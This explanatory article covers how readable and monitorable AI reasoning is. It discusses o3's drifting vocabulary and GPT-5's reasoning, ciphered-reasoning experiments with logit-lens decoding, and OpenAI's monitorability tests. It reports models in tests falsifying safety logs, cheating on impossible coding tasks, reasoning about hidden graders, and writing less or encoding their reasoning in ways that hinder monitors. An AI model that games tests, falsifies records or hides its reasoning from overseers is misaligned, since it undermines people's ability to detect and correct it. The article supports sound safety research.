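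The odd words were more frequent on GPQA than in the tests for scheming. *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, a page from the Cognitive Revolution podcast about an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, adds that they spread faster on GPQA during training. If o3 had developed the words to conceal misconduct, they should have been most common where it had something to conceal, which it doesn't when answering GPQA's chemistry questions.

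Some of the words recur in fixed phrases. In one scheming test, 100 of the 114 uses of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade". A single token could probably do whatever that phrase does for the model.

### Attempts to work out the meanings

Asking o3 what these words mean has not helped. One forum user gave it a string of eight of them and told it to think until it had worked out their meaning. o3 tried the words' lengths, initials and synonyms. Then it fell into a loop, repeating 14 times a 14-word phrase made of the same words, and never connected its own text with the phrase it was analysing. Schoen has said that if a user asks o3 in conversation why it kept writing "illusions", it denies having used the word.

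This doesn't prove that the words are meaningless. OpenAI's models write their reasoning and replies in separate channels, and a model may be able to use a word in its reasoning that it can't explain, much as people follow rules of grammar they can't state. Oddly, though, o3 failed to recognize the words even while using them in the same chain.

Another user put some of the words into a request for a sudoku puzzle. o3 ignored them, but it remarked on random words such as "glitch" when the user put those in instead. The user suggested that the odd words might be filler. Someone who repeated the experiment found a less clear contrast. Both users saw only summaries of the reasoning, which could have left out a remark.

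The words are easier to interpret in context. In one chain of thought, o3 wrote that a developer's instruction "overshadows" a user's, where standard English would use "overrides". Readers can often guess what "disclaim illusions of" means, and "craft" seems to mark the move from reasoning to composing a reply. These uses are grammatical and fit their sentences, so the words can't all be filler.

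The meaning of the capitalized "Myself" is less clear. Schoen thinks the model uses it for the particular instance that is reasoning, rather than the ChatGPT persona that talks to users. In a game where each player can cooperate or betray the other, the model reasoned that "Myself" could betray, since it would disappear after collecting the reward anyway. But a chain of thought from another test has both "Myself (analysis channel)" and "Myself as ChatGPT" within a few lines, so the model doesn't keep to that distinction.

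*人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese article on the same interview, reports Schoen's estimate that the words are close to their English meaning about a third of the time and too vague to pin down about two-thirds of the time. This is one expert's impression rather than a count, but few people outside OpenAI have read as many of these chains. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the meanings shift with context and never become fixed. A private code in the strict sense, where each symbol always means the same thing, would be easier to work with because each symbol would only need to be deciphered once.

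1a3orn's removal test would be more direct, but outsiders can't apply it to o3 because they have no access to its raw reasoning. They can run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, but Apollo and OpenAI did not find the vocabulary in that model.

### Words for whoever is grading

In a post that OpenAI published in March 2026, Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined how the meanings developed. They used versions of o3 saved during its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They were studying "metagaming", which they define as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. For example, a model fixing a bug is metagaming if it reasons about what hidden tests will run on its code and whether they would catch a shortcut.

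Metagaming became more common as training went on, in hard engineering tasks as well as in tests of alignment. On the alignment tests, the share of chains in which the model explicitly said it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the model had not trained on such tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because in a test that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

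The vocabulary changed along with the reasoning. The researchers tracked "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" through a single training run, recording how often each word appeared at each stage and whether it referred to something inside or outside the scenario. The words were rare early on, then became more common and more often referred to an outside grader or overseer. This change in what the words referred to is semantic drift in the sense used here.

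These words save almost no tokens. "Reward" is a common word and almost certainly a single token, so writing "scoreboard" instead saves nothing. "Redwood" might save some, because the model used it for almost anything to do with safety, deception or evaluation. It is the name of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and the model wrote it more often than "OpenAI" in the five tests studied. But even in the test where it was most common, it appeared only about 0.35 times per 1,000 tokens. If each use replaced a phrase three tokens longer, it would shorten the chain of thought by about 0.1%.

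Such shifts in meaning can mislead a careful reader. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes recognized it was being evaluated but attributed the evaluation to Redwood Research. METR described this as a mistake, but OpenAI points out that the model may have been using "Redwood" as a general word for such tests.

The researchers found "watchers" and "scoreboard" only through extensive manual reading, whereas a frequency comparison had easily picked out "disclaim" and "illusions". The repurposed words were probably hard to spot because they fit naturally into their sentences. A monitor that searches for "grader" or "evaluation" would miss them too, though another language model reading the whole passage might interpret them correctly.

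The model used "evaluation" and "training" almost interchangeably, as it did "reward", "grade" and "score". By the end of this training, the researchers had trouble answering even simple questions, such as whether the model believed it was being tested. They also could not tell from its chains of thought why it took harmful actions, because long chains often included several incompatible reasons.

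Safety training had uneven effects on metagaming. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of chains to 2.7%, and falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score could stop the model from being deployed, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. OpenAI does not yet know whether the fall in the log test means the model stopped reasoning about graders or only stopped writing about them. A count of metagaming could also fall just because the model's words for graders changed during safety training.

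### GPT-5 and later models

The excerpts from GPT-5's reasoning that METR published in 2025 contain "illusions" and "overshadow". They also show a new pattern in which a few stray quotation marks appear mid-sentence where a word should be. This happens in several places, and readers cannot recover the missing words from the text.

METR examined 81 records of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, at work with its reasoning visible. It again found non-standard language, and limited evidence that it was less common than in GPT-5. One excerpt contains a plan for a program that reuses known solutions to programming problems, with a caveat that some may be invalid because of "code illusions". The rest of the excerpt is terse but clear, and a programmer could follow the plan without knowing what the phrase meant.

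Andresen thinks the models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 became steadily more legible, which would suggest that OpenAI was deliberately correcting the problem. There is little published evidence for this. Two GPT-5.2 reasoning chains in another paper have none of o3's odd words, but a forum user who read them thought they still resembled o3's reasoning in other ways.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, changed in a different way, by using more non-Latin scripts in its reasoning. In OpenAI's system card for the model, Apollo reports that these scripts made up 0.55% of its reasoning tokens, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and they were more common when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops.

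These figures measure language mixing, not changes in meaning. A chain of thought full of "vantage" and "illusions" would score zero, so GPT-5's low figure is compatible with METR's excerpts. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex may be easier to read than o3's English, since a translator can look them up.

Saving tokens is an unlikely reason for the increase. The GPT-5 family's tokenizer needs more tokens for news in Chinese, Arabic or Hindi than for the same news in English. Some individual words can take fewer, but even if every non-Latin token replaced two English ones, a chain of 10,000 tokens would be only about 55 tokens shorter. At a penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens, that saving would be worth about 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The link with repetitive loops is also evidence against efficiency as the reason.

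### Four explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Compression under a length penalty | The odd words take fewer tokens than what they replace, and useless repetition becomes rarer |
| Drift because nothing rewards normal English | Meanings change gradually during reinforcement learning, whether or not this saves tokens |
| Side effects of safety training | The odd text appears or increases after safety training |
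| Habits inherited from earlier models | A new model uses the same odd words as its predecessor |

Repetition is the main evidence against compression. The loop in which o3 wrote a 14-word phrase 14 times took at least 196 tokens. A penalty of 0.02 per 1,000 tokens would lower the reward for that loop by about 0.004. That is about 65 times the penalty for the tokens that DeepSeek-V3.2's abbreviations wasted in the passage 1a3orn measured. The user had put the odd words in the prompt, which may have set off the loop, but o3's chains on other tasks also contain strings such as "disclaim disclaim". The repeated words may give the model extra passes through its network, in which case it is lengthening its reasoning to get more computation, not compressing it.

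1a3orn also concludes that if o3's style is less efficient than English, both a length penalty and the cost of running the model should push developers away from it. Pressure to shorten the reasoning would then make it easier to read.

Outsiders don't know whether OpenAI penalized length when it trained o3. One forum user had assumed it did, then realized there was no particular reason to believe so. A length penalty could still explain the clipped grammar in these chains of thought. In a test about an executive named Kyle who plans to delete the model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops", leaving out "is" and "the". Dropping such words is ordinary shorthand, which is different from writing phrases like "vantage illusions parted".

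The changes in "watchers" and "scoreboard" are consistent with drift, because they developed gradually during reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts, so it also rewards any odd words in a successful one. One forum user compares this to an athlete who eats the same breakfast before two great games and then eats it before every game. Once a word is common, the model may learn to use it for something. Meta reported a similar pattern when it trained a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became less common at first, but it could become more common later, after some attempts that contained it had succeeded.

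Andresen, like 1a3orn's critics, compares drift in models with changes in human languages. The Old English word *gesælig*, for example, meant something like "blessed", and over a thousand years it became "silly". The model has to use its own words on later passes, so a chain of thought has a listener, which the comparison leaves out. That should keep the useful words somewhat consistent, but it doesn't tie them to their English meanings, because the same training adjusts how the model writes and reads them.

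Safety training seems to explain much of the repetition. After the 2025 paper, OpenAI and Apollo released a few chains of thought from a version of o3 that had not yet had safety training. "Myself" and "Redwood" were already common in them, but according to a researcher with access to the data, strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer than in the finished model. OpenAI's safety training at this stage included worked examples of reasoning, so it acted directly on the chain of thought. The researcher had not expected it to make the text worse. Too few chains were released for outsiders to check the difference in rates, but if the difference is real, the most famous examples of Thinkish are poor evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning on correct answers.

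Inheritance explains why the same words reappear in GPT-5. Models that drifted independently would be unlikely to settle on the same uses of "illusions" and "overshadow". OpenAI may have started GPT-5's training with reasoning written by o3, as 1a3orn suspects, or built both models on the same base model. If so, gpt-oss-120b could lack these words because OpenAI filtered its training examples. The foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex need another explanation, since they were very rare in the earlier models that Apollo measured.

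### Whether drift is the default

In 2026, several forum users argued about what o3 implies for other models. One side, which includes researchers who worked on the o3 studies, holds that reinforcement learning on outcomes makes words drift from their usual meanings unless developers train against it, and that this drift alone makes a chain of thought harder to monitor. According to Techno 之王, Schoen's explanation is that nothing in training requires the chain of thought to be standard English. This side does not claim that models will invent an alien language or that o3's loops are useful.

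The other side regards o3 as an outlier. One defender of this view has read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and found all of it much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3, and some probably had more reinforcement learning, so neither high ability nor heavy training seems to make such a dialect inevitable. On this view, legibility depends on incidental details, especially how a model reasons when reinforcement learning begins. 1a3orn adds that o3's repetitive text looks like the product of a flawed training setup, and that a better one would have improved both performance and readability.

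Those who think drift is the default reply that most companies don't disclose how they train chains of thought. Gemini's and Grok's chains may be readable because their developers trained them to be, in which case their readability isn't evidence about what happens by default. Opponents object that this makes the claim impossible to test, since unreadable chains count as support and readable ones are attributed to the developer's intervention. The objection is fair for released models, but a training run with a published method could still settle the question.

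R1-Zero comes closest to such a run, because DeepSeek did nothing to make its reasoning readable. Both sides cite it as evidence. DeepSeek called its chains of thought hard to read, but the defender of the outlier view remembers them as far more legible than o3's. Jozdien's poor legibility score for R1-Zero isn't enough to settle the disagreement, because a hosting fault accounted for most of R1's similar score in the same study.

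The two sides are also partly measuring different things. A chain can read like fluent English even though some of its words have changed meaning, and OpenAI needed extensive manual reading to notice this in its own model. Someone who reads a few hundred chains from Qwen or Gemini would spot "vantage illusions parted" at once but could easily miss a word like "watchers". So the readability of other models is good evidence that o3's worst text is unusual, but weaker evidence that meanings stay fixed elsewhere. However, the only measurements of changing meanings come from one training run at one company, and 1a3orn points out that calling a grader "watchers" is a very small step toward a new language.

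Anthropic's Claude models reason in clear English and might have been the best counterexample. But according to an account in the forum dispute, Anthropic has said that it directly rewarded and penalized chains of thought until it stopped with the Claude 4.5 models. The 4.5 models still learned from reasoning written by earlier models before their own reinforcement learning began. Their reasoning stayed readable, which the defender of the outlier view takes as a sign that a good starting style is enough to keep it that way.

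It later emerged that Anthropic had accidentally shown chains of thought to the grader that assigns rewards during part of the training of several recent models, without instructing it what to do with them. The other side concludes that every Claude model has been trained under some pressure on its chain of thought. But nobody outside Anthropic knows how strongly an uninstructed grader favours tidy prose, and OpenAI's safety training apparently made o3's chains less legible even though it acted on them directly. Such pressure can make a chain of thought more or less legible, so Claude's clear English doesn't show what its reasoning would have looked like without that pressure.

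## Experiments in which models had to find or use a private code

Outsiders can't tell which rewards produced o3's vocabulary, because OpenAI hasn't described them in enough detail. In laboratory experiments, researchers choose the rewards themselves. Some of these experiments started with networks that knew no language, and others started with language models. In one, researchers taught a model a known cipher to see whether they could still recover its reasoning.

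### Signalling games

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019), two small neural networks had to agree on names for 1,000 items. In each round, the speaker network received one item and wrote a message of up to 30 symbols. The listener network read the message and guessed the item, and training rewarded the pair if the guess was right. Neither network had seen any human language, so the symbols meant nothing at first. The items' frequencies roughly imitated those of words, with the most common item coming up in 13% of rounds, 1,000 times as often as the rarest.

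Human languages tend to have short forms for common words, which keeps the average length down. With 40 symbols, one of which marks the end of the message, the best possible code would give the most common item an empty message, the next 39 items one symbol each, and the other 960 two symbols each. That code would average 2.3 symbols per message, counting the end marker. The networks' code averaged 29.4 symbols, almost the maximum, and gave the most common items the longest messages.

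To find out why, Chaabouni and colleagues examined networks that had not yet been trained. An untrained speaker wrote at random, with no preference for long messages. But an untrained listener's internal states differed more between the long messages of trained speakers than between short ones, which made the long messages easier to tell apart. The speaker also faced no penalty for length. When the researchers added a small penalty for each symbol, the average message length fell to 7.2 and the common items got the shorter messages. But fewer pairs then learned to communicate, and the number fell further as the penalty rose.

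In *LazImpa*, Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) tested which symbols the listener used by replacing one at a time with a random symbol and checking whether the guess changed. Without a penalty on length, only 11% of the symbols made any difference, and nearly all of those were at the end of the message. Much of the rest was the same symbol repeated.

They then penalized the speaker for longer messages, in proportion to the 45th power of accuracy. This kept the penalty small until communication worked, and at 90% accuracy it was still less than 1% of its full strength. They also made the listener guess after every symbol and rewarded it in training for guessing correctly early. With both changes, the average message length fell to 3.8 symbols.

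| Code for 1,000 items | Average symbols per message |
|---|---|
| Networks with no cost on length | 29.4 |
| Random typing | 21.3 |
| Networks with a fixed cost (Chaabouni and colleagues) | 7.2 |
| Networks with a gradual cost and an early-guessing listener (Rita and colleagues) | 3.8 |
| The 1,000 most common English words | 3.7 |
| Shortest possible | 2.3 |

In this second experiment, the length penalty on the speaker had almost no effect by itself. Shorter messages lost the informative symbols at the end, so accuracy fell, which switched the penalty off again. Rita and colleagues conclude that an efficient code needs pressure on both speaker and listener. That conclusion is too general, since the fixed penalty in the earlier experiment shortened messages a good deal without any change to the listener. But the two results together show that the effect of a length penalty depends on how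 the listener uses the message, and that a code can work well even when most of it is padding.

These networks differ from a reasoning model in ways that limit the comparison. They started without a readable language, so any code they found was bound to be private, whereas a language model starts with English, which already works. The speaker and listener were also separate networks, while a language model reads its own output. Their signals only had to identify an item, but a chain of thought also has to hold intermediate results, and each of its tokens gives the model another pass of computation.

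### Facebook's negotiating bots

A better-known experiment, *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), started with English by training small networks on 5,808 conversations in which two people divided up books, hats and balls that they valued differently. The networks then practised against each other, and reinforcement learning rewarded each one for the value of the items it obtained.

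When the researchers trained both negotiators this way, the language diverged from English. They therefore kept one fixed and gave the other a round of training on the human conversations after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. The trained negotiator still became slightly worse at predicting what people would write (its perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.86), though Lewis and colleagues point out that this could reflect a change in bargaining strategy as well as in language.

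Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reprints some of the divergent text. One bot kept repeating "to me", while the other wrote lines such as "you i everything else" followed by a long row of full stops. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. The linguist Mark Liberman, who wrote the post, was willing to call the system a language in the loose sense of "machine language", but doubted that it had the phrase and sentence structure of a human language.

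Some news stories claimed that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. The Independent corrected this, quoting Lewis's explanation that "our interest was having bots who could talk to people".

The bots' repetition made their messages longer, although they are sometimes cited as machines that invented a more efficient language. Like the padded signals, their messages show that a code can be long when the reward does not penalize length. The language drifted when both sides were learning and needed less correction when one side stayed fixed, which is more relevant here. A reasoning model is closer to the first case, because the same network writes and reads the reasoning, and reinforcement learning changes how it does both.

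### Language models in similar games

People who repeatedly describe the same pictures to each other quickly develop shorthand, such as "the dinosaur" for "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur". Language models generally don't do this unless trained to.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play such a game with abstract shapes and compared them with 42 pairs of people. The agents found the right shape in 95% of rounds, but their descriptions started long and stayed long. Dividing total words by rounds gives about 129 words per round for the agents and 21 for the people. The agents in a pair used very similar wording, but so did agents from different pairs, so the similarity came from the model's habits rather than from a code each pair had developed.

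In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025), several leading models failed to shorten their descriptions of everyday objects over six repetitions. After training on examples from television scripts, in which characters refer to something briefly once they have introduced it, open models shortened their messages by up to 26%.

The closest test of a length penalty is *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025). A speaker based on Google's Gemma-3-12B wrote four descriptions of a picture, and a second model guessed the picture from each. Training then favoured the shortest description that led to a correct guess. The researchers also trained versions of the speaker for success alone and for brevity alone.

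When the training rewarded both success and brevity, the speaker's messages to human listeners became 41% shorter over a game with photographs, while success rose by about 15%. When it rewarded success alone, messages grew 7% longer. When it rewarded brevity alone, messages were short but often failed.

No person took part in the training, so nothing directly rewarded messages that people could read. The speaker could have found strings that only the other model could decode, but it produced ordinary shorthand. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people responded 52% faster than at first. This is good evidence that a length penalty doesn't by itself push a language model out of human language. But Vaduguru and colleagues trained only the speaker, so it had a fixed listener, which a reasoning model doesn't have. The listener kept the usual meanings of words, much like Facebook's fixed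 negotiator, so a word used outside its English meaning would have led to wrong guesses.

### Telling models to invent a language

Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, explicitly asked models to invent languages. A sender saw ten images, made up a concise vocabulary for them and used it to describe one. A receiver given the vocabulary then tried to identify the described image. With descriptions of about ten characters, GPT-4o identified the correct flag 89% of the time using an invented language, compared with 79% using ordinary English of the same length.

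The saving is smaller than it looks. GPT-4o's vocabularies had about 11 entries on average for ten images, so in many cases it had given each picture its own name. The names included blends such as "Snowswoop", which is one word but probably several tokens. The sender also had to write out definitions before anyone could use the words. In a chain of thought, those definitions would add to the length, and the model would have to reuse the words many times before they saved any tokens.

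Carmeli and colleagues also told senders to make their messages hard for an outsider to understand. Fifteen people identified the right flag 85% of the time from five words of ordinary English, but only 31% of the time from five words of the deliberately obscure language. They scored 43% on the concise language, but that comparison is unfair because those messages had only one word. Guessing would have scored 10%.

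A fresh copy of GPT-4o that knew nothing of the obscure language scored 53%, better than the people. When the copy first made up its own code for the same images, it scored 71%, although it had never seen the sender's vocabulary. Other models did much worse on the same messages. A copy of a model may therefore interpret that model's code better than a person or a different model can.

That advantage could disappear after further training. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that language drifts differently in each run of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Unlike the two copies of GPT-4o, models from separate runs are not identical, so one might not be able to follow another's reasoning even if both were trained on the same tasks.

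The same paper proves that this kind of training allows unlimited drift, while training on fixed examples keeps drift below a fixed limit. This is compatible with the finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that reinforcement learning tends to stay near the original model, because the proof shows only that unlimited drift is possible. The proof also doesn't require that drift save tokens. The paper also proves that limiting drift limits the highest average reward the model can reach, which would give developers a reason to tolerate drift, though this doesn't establish how much reward they would lose in practice by limiting it.

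### Rewarding mathematics that doesn't look like mathematics

In all these games, the messages only had to describe something. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* tested whether reinforcement learning could find an unreadable code that was useful for reasoning. The researcher gave Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics problems and rewarded correct answers reached through text that Claude 3.5 Haiku judged to be unlike human mathematics. In the strict version, Haiku first picked out the lines that looked most like ordinary mathematical reasoning and rated only those, so unreadable text elsewhere didn't count.

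The set-up was designed to help the model find a code. In the prompt, the model was told that its reasoning could be strange and didn't need to make sense to a person. The judge rated the text on a scale instead of passing or failing it, so making the text slightly less readable could earn slightly more reward.

Under the strict judge, the model found no way of writing that was both illegible and useful in about 4,000 training steps. Each step included 16 attempts at each of 64 problems, so the whole run included about 4.1 million attempts. That isn't far below the 5.3 million that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, though the attempts in this experiment averaged only about 250 tokens. The model's unreadable text was much the same whatever the problem, so it can't have contained much of the working for each one.

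Accuracy with unreadable text rose slowly. The researcher attributes most of the rise to the model getting better at answering without any reasoning and memorizing the problems, which it saw about 40 times each. The scores come from those same training problems, so memorization should have made the unreadable runs look better than they were. Even so, their accuracy stayed far below that of very short runs with readable reasoning.

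The researcher warns against relying heavily on this result, since the model was weak and the experiment tried few training settings against the strict judge. One commenter thought a model would need to be 10 to 1,000 times larger to develop such a code. The researcher suggests that small models may not understand English well enough to explore ways of compressing it. If so, the failure is weak evidence about the largest current models.

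The experiment is also an indirect test of a length penalty, because it rewarded unreadability rather than brevity. A model under a length penalty could make small, readable changes that each save a token, and the penalty would reward further changes only if they saved more tokens.

Experiments by Ramji and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is getting a code started. They used reinforcement learning to train three models to reason in new tokens that had no initial meaning. Without preparation, all three scored 0.4 to 2.2 percentage points below the original model on MATH-500. When the researchers first used written reasoning to give the tokens meaning, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by a further 2.6 to 3.6 points. So training on outcomes can refine a private code that already works, even where it fails to find one. The preparation used 600,000 examples, mainly because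 the researchers were deliberately trying to create a code. Nothing comparable happens by accident in ordinary training, though gradual shifts in the meanings of words could produce a private code more slowly.

### Reasoning in a cipher

Researchers can give the model a code so that it doesn't have to discover one. The simplest codes are ciphers, which disguise ordinary text by a fixed rule. ROT-13 moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "Paris" becomes "Cnevf", and applying the rule again restores the original.

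In *All Code, No Thought* (2025), the main study of reasoning in ciphers, Guo and colleagues (a different group from the DeepSeek researchers) found that models lose less accuracy when they reason in a cipher that is common in their initial training text. Models reason better in ROT-13, which people have long used online to hide spoilers, than in an obscure cipher.

If familiarity is what matters, a model looking for a shorter way to write should lose less accuracy with notes and abbreviations than with a newly evolved code, at least until it has had a lot of practice with the code. Human shorthand appears often in the original training text, while the new code doesn't appear there at all.

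Even ROT-13 is hard for some capable models. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) prompted four open models, including DeepSeek-R1, to reason in ROT-13. None could do so coherently, even when the prompt included the letter substitution table and asked only for the capital of Hawaii. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, was able to reason in the cipher.

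Ciphers of this kind also use more tokens. "Paris" is usually a single token, while its ROT-13 form, "Cnevf", probably takes several. When Fang and Marks converted chains of thought to ROT-13, the chains used more tokens, and they had to cut some short. A length penalty would therefore discourage a model from using a letter cipher. A model might still adopt one to hide its reasoning, but it would need a different incentive to do so.

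### Recovering the meaning from inside the model

Because prompting had failed, Fang and Marks trained a 70-billion-parameter model to think in ROT-13. DeepSeek had made the model by training Meta's Llama on R1's reasoning. Fang and Marks collected the model's ordinary responses to a large set of chat requests, converted the reasoning to ROT-13 and left the answers in English. They then trained a small set of added weights on 85,500 of these examples.

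The model answered 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a well-known person was born or died. One question described the person only as the first American woman in space, so the model had to work out that she was Sally Ride and that her state was California. The model gave the right capital 72% of the time. In its ciphered reasoning, it named the right person in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for misspellings. Without the original model's score on the same questions, these figures don't show how much the cipher reduced accuracy.

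The researchers then tried to recover the reasoning from the model's internal states, without using the cipher's rule. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer. While the model was spelling out a ciphered word, the predictions from its later middle layers often matched the English word, with the best match around layer 58 of 80. The last layers converted the word into the cipher's letters.

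To reconstruct a whole chain, Fang and Marks took the most likely token at layer 58 for each position, then dropped repeated words and predictions below a certain confidence. This left a rough string of English words, which a small language model rewrote as a paragraph. A larger model graded from 0 to 10 how closely the paragraph matched the true text. Fang and Marks describe the accuracy as substantial but give the grades only in a chart, without exact figures. Filtering by confidence clearly improved the grades, while averaging over several layers made little difference.

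In the published example about Sally Ride, the reconstruction had the right person, state and capital, and it kept the model's doubts about whether she was born in California. But it also said that she was born in Sacramento, which the original did not say. The small model had turned a list of nearby words into a fluent but false sentence, and an overseer reading only the reconstruction would have no way to notice the error.

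In another example, the model had to name the capital of the state where the US secretary of state in 2009 was born. Its ciphered text mentioned only Hillary Clinton, but the reconstruction started with Condoleezza Rice. The error came from the model's internal states, which repeatedly pointed to "Cond" before the model wrote Clinton's name. Rice held the office until January 2009, so the model may have considered her without writing her name. If so, the logit lens recovered something that a perfect translation of the cipher would have missed.

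Fang and Marks had some success with probes as well. They recorded the model's internal state for a plain phrase such as "Sally Ride" and looked for similar states during the ciphered reasoning. The similarity peaked where the ciphered text mentioned her. A probe like this can help an investigator who knows what to look for, such as a plan to cheat, but it won't reveal a subject nobody thought to search for.

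ROT-13 is an easy case for these methods. Each ciphered word corresponds to exactly one English word, and every training example began as English reasoning. Training also changed the model only lightly, so the simplest solution was probably to keep reasoning much as before and convert the words at the end. Fang and Marks acknowledge that reinforcement learning could produce a code that maps less neatly onto English, and could also move the model's internal states further from English.

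The logit lens can only return tokens in the vocabulary, so it might not explain a private code like Ramji and colleagues' 64 tokens. Their model came to use one token far more than the others across many kinds of problem, and no single English word is likely to capture what that token does. The lens might return a vague word or the code token itself. Words with shifted meanings, like o3's "watchers", pose a different problem, because the lens could correctly return "watchers" without showing what the word now means.

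Checking the result would also be harder. Fang and Marks could reverse the cipher and compare their reconstruction with the true text, but an evolved code has no known correct translation. Investigators would have to test a proposed translation by using it to predict what the model does next, or by changing part of the code and seeing whether the answer changes as the translation implies. If the code drifts differently in each training run, they would have to repeat much of that work for every new model.

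## From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra: what readers lose when less reasoning is written

The codes in those experiments were hard to read, but they were still text. OpenAI has since found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, provides a monitor with much less information than that of its predecessor, mainly because Astra writes less.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

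*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced OpenAI's tests. In each test, a model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, reads some of what the first produced and answers a question about what it did. The 13 tests run in 24 environments and fall into three types.

Intervention tests change one thing in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a list of symptoms. The monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with only a few known routes to the solution, so if the answer is right, the monitor should find one of those routes in the chain of thought. Outcome tests use behaviour that researchers can check directly. If a model passes the tests on an impossible coding task, for example, it must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

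The score multiplies two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor flags, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 20% of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Flagging cases by coin toss scores 0.25, and flagging every case scores 0. Neither rate depends on how common the behaviour is, so the score can be used to compare models that cheat at different rates.

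Intervention tests need an adjustment because nobody can tell whether a hint caused any single answer. Suppose a model picks a certain option 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint raised the rate by 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the answers that match it. A monitor that flags at least that share gets the full true positive rate (TPR). But in Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the hint caused 94% of the matching answers. The monitor could miss a quarter of the answers the hint caused and still get the full TPR.

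### Longer reasoning is easier to monitor

Monitorability was generally low when chains of thought were short, and it generally rose when models reasoned for longer. A monitor that saw only the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote its reasoning in clear English, yet on the tests that needed no tools, its reasoning was the least monitorable of the models compared. Despite its odd vocabulary, o3 was about as monitorable for the length of its output as Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model. But the monitors were all OpenAI models, so they may have understood o3 better than a person would, much as a fresh copy of GPT-4o understood another copy's invented language.

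Guan and colleagues also discuss the argument that pressure to shorten reasoning could push it toward a more efficient language than English. They measured monitorability during the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip partway through the Codex-Max run. Most of the changes followed the number of reasoning tokens. If either model's language became denser, this did little to stop a capable monitor from following the reasoning. But they studied only two runs and did not compare them with runs that had a different length penalty.

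One apparent decline during o3's training turned out to be a statistical error. In that test, the prompt gives the model a reason to answer badly on purpose. Late in training, the model had almost stopped doing so, and most of the cases the monitor seemed to miss were ordinary wrong answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected the error in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* by using 18 of the 30 attempts under each condition to decide whether the prompt had a real effect and the other 12 to calculate the score. With this rule, too few valid cases remain late in training to report a result.

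The researchers also trained a model about the size of o4-mini, rewarding it for chains of thought that made its later actions hard to predict. It mostly responded by writing far less, which was apparently easier to learn than a private code. Later in training, some chains consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". Guan and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a hidden message, though they can't fully rule it out.

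### Paying for more text

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of the same research, describes a way to make models easier to monitor by having them write more. The researchers trained a family of models, varying the computing power used for initial training by a factor of 100. They then gave each model reinforcement learning on the same problems and compared the models at equal levels of ability.

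A small model that reasoned for longer could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its behaviour was easier to predict from what it wrote, though it used more computing power in total. Spending that extra computing power on longer reasoning by the large model would have given slightly better answers but lower monitorability. OpenAI calls the sacrifice involved in choosing the small model a "monitorability tax".

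The size of the tax is uncertain, because OpenAI trained each model only once, measured ability on problems similar to those in training, and didn't count the extra waiting time. Still, the result shows a drawback of brevity that a length penalty doesn't account for. The penalty discourages long chains of thought even when the extra text is what lets a monitor catch misconduct.

Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also made it easier to monitor. The new reasoning it wrote in response helped the monitor more than its direct answers did. Follow-up questions use extra tokens only when someone wants to check the model more closely.

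### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

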